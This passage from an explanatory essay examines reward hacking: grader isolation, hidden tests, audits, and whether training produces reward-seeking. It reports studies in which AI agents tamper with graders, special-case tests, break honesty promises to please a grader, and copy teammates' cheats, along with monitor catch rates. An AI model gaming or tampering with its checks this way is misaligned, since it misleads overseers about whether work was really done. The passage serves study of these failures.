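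Most of the errors Garg found were of this kind. Optimisation makes them more serious, because a short proof of the wrong statement is easier to find than a long proof of the right one. If the agent also writes the formal statement, it can choose one that is easy to prove, and the checker's approval then means very little. The designer has to write or review the statements, and reject proofs that add extra assumptions.

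Soundness also doesn't stop an agent from changing the verdict after the checker produces it. But a proof checker is easier to protect than a dirt sensor, since the agent only needs to send it text.

### Isolated graders, hidden tests and several graders

If the agent cannot influence the grader at all, the dominance proof's assumption about how reward is computed holds, and the proof applies again. In principle, isolation is therefore a complete remedy for tampering, but whether a particular grader is isolated depends on its hardware and software. In an earlier version of the benchmark *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent used a flaw in the environment to gain control of the separate system that ran the grader. Everitt and colleagues expected in 2019 that isolation would not keep up with increasingly capable agents.

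Most environments are less secure than they could be, so isolation is still worth improving. Thaman found that simple measures, such as removing the grader's files from the agent's workspace, cut exploits by 87.7% without lowering task success. For the cleaning robot, though, isolation can protect only the reward program, because the sensor has to observe the room and the robot can put things in front of it.

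Hidden tests address a different weakness: an agent can write a program that works only on the tests it has seen. Suppose the grader draws 50 random inputs after the agent submits its program. A correct program always passes, while one that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes all 50 tests about 8% of the time, and one that is wrong on 1% passes about 61% of the time. If the agent can only submit a program, writing a correct one is therefore strictly better than writing a flawed one, although the margin shrinks as the flaw gets rarer.

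This restores a dominance claim only for tasks the agent can do. An agent that can't write a correct program still gets more reward on average by submitting a flawed one than by admitting failure. The tests also have to be new each time, because if the grader uses the same hidden tests throughout training, every reward reveals a little about them and the agent can gradually learn to pass them.

Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss and prevented tampering, but the models could still write programs that special-cased the tested inputs. *EvilGenie* (2025), which compares hidden tests, model judges and the detection of edited test files, concludes that the best choice depends on whether the aim is to limit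 errors in the scores or to find every case of cheating.

Using several graders lowers the return from cheating. Suppose each sensor the robot covers reduces its return by 0.15. With one sensor, covering it returns 9.85, which beats the 9.8 from cleaning. If the reward follows the majority of three sensors, the robot has to cover two of them, which returns 9.7, so cleaning is better. But if the room gets dirty every ten steps, cleaning returns 9.69, and covering two sensors is better again.

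To restore a dominance claim with several graders, the designer needs a firm limit on how many the agent can corrupt, like the number q in the theorem about corrupted states. Such a limit is plausible for sensors in locked rooms, but much less so for language models used as judges, because they tend to share weaknesses. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three accept only 0.1% of wrong answers. If they make the same errors, all three accept the same 10%, and training will favour those answers.

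### Audits and appeals

Random audits with penalties can restore a dominance claim even when the everyday grader is easy to fool. Suppose an accepted answer normally earns 1, but a more careful judge audits a fraction a of accepted answers. A hacked answer that the judge catches earns −L. If the judge catches every hacked answer it audits, the average reward for hacking is (1 − a) − aL. An honest failure earns 0, so hacking is worse than admitting failure whenever L is greater than (1 − a)/a. The penalty must be more than 3 if the judge audits a quarter of accepted answers, and more than 99 if it audits 1%.

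Real judges miss some hacks. Zhong and colleagues found that language models used as monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short programming problems, but only 42–65% on larger software projects. At an audit rate of one quarter, a judge that catches half the hacked answers it audits raises the penalty needed from above 3 to above 7. If some type of hack always fools the judge, no penalty is large enough to deter it. Audits let the designer use a cheap grader for most answers, but the claim that intended behaviour dominates then depends on how reliably the judge detects hacks.

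Besides audits, designers could borrow appeals and confessions from legal institutions. An agent could appeal against a task it considers impossible or a verdict it considers wrong, and confess to shortcuts in a separate step. Higher judges with more time and computing power could settle disputes and check a random sample of undisputed cases. Appeals help with impossible tasks, where cheating is otherwise the only way to earn any reward. A simple form of appeal is to let the agent flag a faulty task for a human.

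These extra layers make cheating harder because an agent has to get past more judges and avoid incriminating itself. They don't restore a dominance claim unless the highest judge is reliable, for the same reason as with audits.

Appeals and rewards for confessing also give the agent new rewards to exploit. To discourage baseless appeals, a designer might ask the agent for the probability that its appeal will succeed and reward the forecast by the quadratic scoring rule. Under that rule, honesty is the best policy only if the forecaster can't influence the event, but here the forecaster writes the appeal. A hopeless appeal with a forecast of 0 also earns the full score, so the designer would have to penalise appeals or withhold the forecast reward when they fail. Similarly, if a reward for confessing also reinforces the behaviour that came before the confession, the agent learns to cheat so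 that it has something to confess.

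## Whether training produces the behaviour that the proof favours

A dominance proof shows which policy has the highest return, but not whether an agent will end up following it. Economists were the first to encounter this problem, when they found that people often misreport in mechanisms where honesty is provably their best strategy.

### People who misreport when honesty is dominant

Bidding in a second-price auction is much like choosing when to drop out of an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left. A bidder who values the item at $10 should bid $10 in the second-price auction and drop out at $10 in the ascending one. In experiments, people do this more reliably in the ascending auction. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) attributes the difference to the reasoning that each format requires.

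Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, compared at the first point where the two strategies require different actions. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy.

The ascending auction passes the test because, while the price is below $10, quitting gains the bidder nothing and staying in until $10 can't result in a loss. The sealed second-price auction fails because a bid of $11 might win at a price of $8 and gain $2, while a bid of $10 might lose and gain nothing. To see that $10 is still the better bid, the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case and notice that whenever $11 would win at $8, $10 would too.

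Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds, eighteen groups in the sealed auction and eighteen in the ascending one. If everybody bids honestly, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value. In the first five rounds, the two differed by $8.04 on average in the sealed auction and by $3.19 in the ascending one. In the last five rounds, the differences were $4.99 and $1.77. These errors are large, since a winner among honest bidders could expect a profit of only about $4.

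In another game, four players with a random order of priority divided four cash prizes, whose values they all knew. When they submitted ranked lists simultaneously, 36% of games ended differently from how they would have with honest lists, compared with 7% when they picked prizes in turn. Li repeated the game as a single round with prizes twelve times as large, and the figures were 40% and 8%. An honest list ranks the prizes by value, so the players presumably knew what they wanted and misjudged how the rules worked. Their most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first.

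The cleaning robot has a similar problem when each cleaning attempt succeeds with an unknown probability. Persistent cleaning is dominant but not obviously dominant, because it can return less than waiting does. It returns 0 if every attempt fails, while waiting one step and then succeeding returns 0.9. The proof compared the policies under the same sequence of successes and failures. A robot that learns from experience can't make that comparison, since it sees only the results of what it did.

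A bidder can find the honest bid without reasoning through every case. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) compares neighbouring bids in a version of the sealed auction where nobody wins a tie. Raising a bid from $6 to $7 matters only if the highest rival bid is exactly $6, and then a bidder who values the item at $10 gains $4. Each step towards the honest bid therefore either increases the bidder's gain or changes nothing, which would suit a learner that adjusts its behaviour a little at a time. But the average increase may be small. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 0 to 99, raising the bid from $6 to $7 gains 4 cents on average, and raising it from $9 to $10 gains 1 cent.

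### How training can miss the best policy

Most reinforcement learning samples behaviour, measures its reward and makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the best policy is never sampled, training can't strengthen it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the simplest case, the change in a trait's frequency depends on the trait's covariance with reward. If a share p of samples has the trait and those samples earn D more on average than the others, the covariance is p(1 − p)D. If D is 1, the covariance is 0.25 when half the samples have the trait, about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, and 0 when none does.

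*Trait Hitchhiking* also found in simulated training that a trait absent from every sample could not spread, even if it was correlated with reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space matters* points out that exploration determines which policies the reward function evaluates.

This can work in the designer's favour. Covering the dirt sensor returned 10 and cleaning returned 9.8, so no proof could show that cleaning dominates. But if the robot covers the sensor by chance only once in a million runs, and training lasts 10,000 runs, there is a 99% chance that it never covers the sensor and learns to clean instead. The agent can also fail to try the intended policy, for example when a task is so hard that it never produces a correct program.

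Training can also find a worse policy first and keep it. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes the "hot stove effect", the tendency to neglect an option after a bad first outcome. Suppose a brush earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, while a mop always earns 0.5. A robot tries each tool once, then always uses the one with the higher average so far, choosing the brush if they tie. For 20% of robots, the brush fails on the first attempt and they never use it again. Another 5% abandon it after later failures. So 25% of robots end up using the mop forever, although the brush earns 0.8 on average.

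Robots that keep trying both tools now and then would avoid this, but how common each behaviour is at the start still matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls the pattern "rich-get-richer". Suppose a robot starts by cleaning thoroughly 0.1% of the time, for a reward of 1, and wiping quickly 50% of the time, for 0.9. Otherwise it does nothing, for 0. In one standard method, each behaviour has a score, which changes in proportion to how often the robot does it multiplied by its reward minus the average reward. The score for wiping initially rises about 400 times as fast as the score for thorough cleaning. Thorough cleaning becomes rarer for a while, although it earns the highest reward. With exact updates and unlimited time it would still come to dominate, but real training estimates its updates from samples and runs for a limited time.

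*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) shows such stages in a maze. The agent had to reach the cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. It first learned to move up and left at random, then to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if possible. It went straight to the cheese only in the last stage. If training had stopped earlier, it would have produced a simpler and worse policy.

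If the cheese had always been in the corner, heading for the corner and heading for the cheese would have earned the same reward, and training could have produced either. A policy can match the intended one throughout training and differ from it elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. A dominance proof doesn't prevent this. It must show that the intended policy does strictly better than each alternative in at least one environment, but that difference affects training only if the agent encounters that environment during training.

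### Models that side with the grader

A model can match the intended policy in training by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then compare the code the two copies write. They use documents because a capable model might disbelieve a simple statement of the grader's preference in the prompt, or recognise it as a test. The documents also have to describe someone whose preference conflicts with the grader's, because a model told only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing.

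Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training.

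They also tested a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards completing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke its promise close to 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In a separate test, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a copy trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

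These results make it more reasonable to treat a heavily trained model as a reward maximiser. But a proof about the actual reward function predicts such a model's behaviour only if the model's beliefs about that function are correct. The later o3 followed what it believed the grader rewarded, even though the documents behind that belief were false. Li raises the same problem with people, who may reasonably doubt an announcement that honesty is their best strategy. Google's advertising material once appeared to imply that honesty was the best strategy in an auction where it was not.

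The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It differs from o3 in many ways, so the result doesn't show which part of o3's training caused the effect.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behaviour can also change sharply with no further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, all based on released models with fixed weights. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They were told not to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

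In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Agents often still cheated after seeing that a cheat had been rejected. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, 59 still cheated.

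Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission. This fits the finding that 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a single sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 agents who saw only an empty record. The cheat may instead supply a method that the agents hadn't found themselves, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

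An agent that copies a rejected cheat could still be seeking reward. The automatic tests also rejected honest code, so an agent that cared only about passing them lost nothing by trying the cheat. This explanation works less well for copying under the AI reviewer, which read the code and caught nearly every cheat.

Agents could carry the habit of cheating over to a new problem. Among those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

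In MDP terms, the shared record is part of the state. The agents follow one policy throughout, and under it they cheat in some states but not in others. Testing an agent alone therefore reveals little about what it will do in a team, and a proof also reveals little if its states leave out what other agents have done.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target", that reward shapes an agent without becoming what the agent wants. When a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. None of these needs to refer to reward. Selecting for high reward also selects for everything that always accompanies it, so selection alone doesn't show that the robot pursues reward. Theorems that learning converges on the best policy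 don't show this either, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent would do.

The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts this with the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Other researchers argue that whether reward becomes the target depends on how varied the training is. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough diversity lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate even if it is rare at first.

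Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there or through a general strategy, asking what the grader rewards, that works everywhere. Each habit is initially 1,000 times as likely as the general strategy. Each update multiplies the weights of the general strategy and the current environment's habit by 1.1. After 100 updates in a single environment, the odds between the two are unchanged. If the 100 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, the general strategy gains from all of them and each habit from only ten, so the general strategy ends up about five times as likely as each habit.

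This assumes that asking about the grader works as well as the habits do, that the agent sometimes asks from the start, and that learning to ask in one environment carries over to the others. If it doesn't carry over, the advantage disappears.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning. Such measurements could test arguments like the one that varied training favours reward-seeking, which so far rest mostly on qualitative reasoning and toy models. If that argument is correct, it would help explain the trend in o3, although Højmark and colleagues did not vary the diversity of o3's training.

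The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Turner has since accepted that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. But Turner still doubts that ordinary training will produce an agent that wants reward for its own sake, meaning one that would choose reward over completing the task if it could have only one. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, to include a model that pleases its grader in order to protect some other aim. Their experiments show that a model's beliefs about the grader can determine its behaviour, but not why they do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that fit training equally well, and doesn't single it out as the one that will emerge.

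### What a proof is worth on each view

If Turner is right, a dominance proof is weak evidence of what an agent will try to do. It still shows that no behaviour the agent might find will earn more reward than the intended one, so there is no higher-reward alternative for training to move towards. A failed proof is also less alarming on this view, because training cannot reinforce an exploit that the agent never samples.

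If varied training produces reward-seekers, a proof can help predict their behaviour even in situations they never met in training. An agent that works out what earns the most reward should choose the intended behaviour there, provided that it understands the reward and a grader is present. The proof does not cover what the agent does when there is no grader. Gaps in the proof also become more dangerous, because the agent may search for an exploit rather than find one only by chance.

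Even without such a search, an exploit that never appears in training may appear later. The robot that covers its sensor once in a million runs has a 1% chance of doing so during 10,000 training runs. Over a million runs in people's homes, the chance that at least one robot does it is 63%. If the robots no longer learn and keep no shared record, the behaviour may not spread. If they keep learning, it can spread because covering the sensor earns slightly more reward than cleaning. If they can see what worked for other robots, a single case may be enough to spread it. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat in the record raised the share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated from 9% to 86%.
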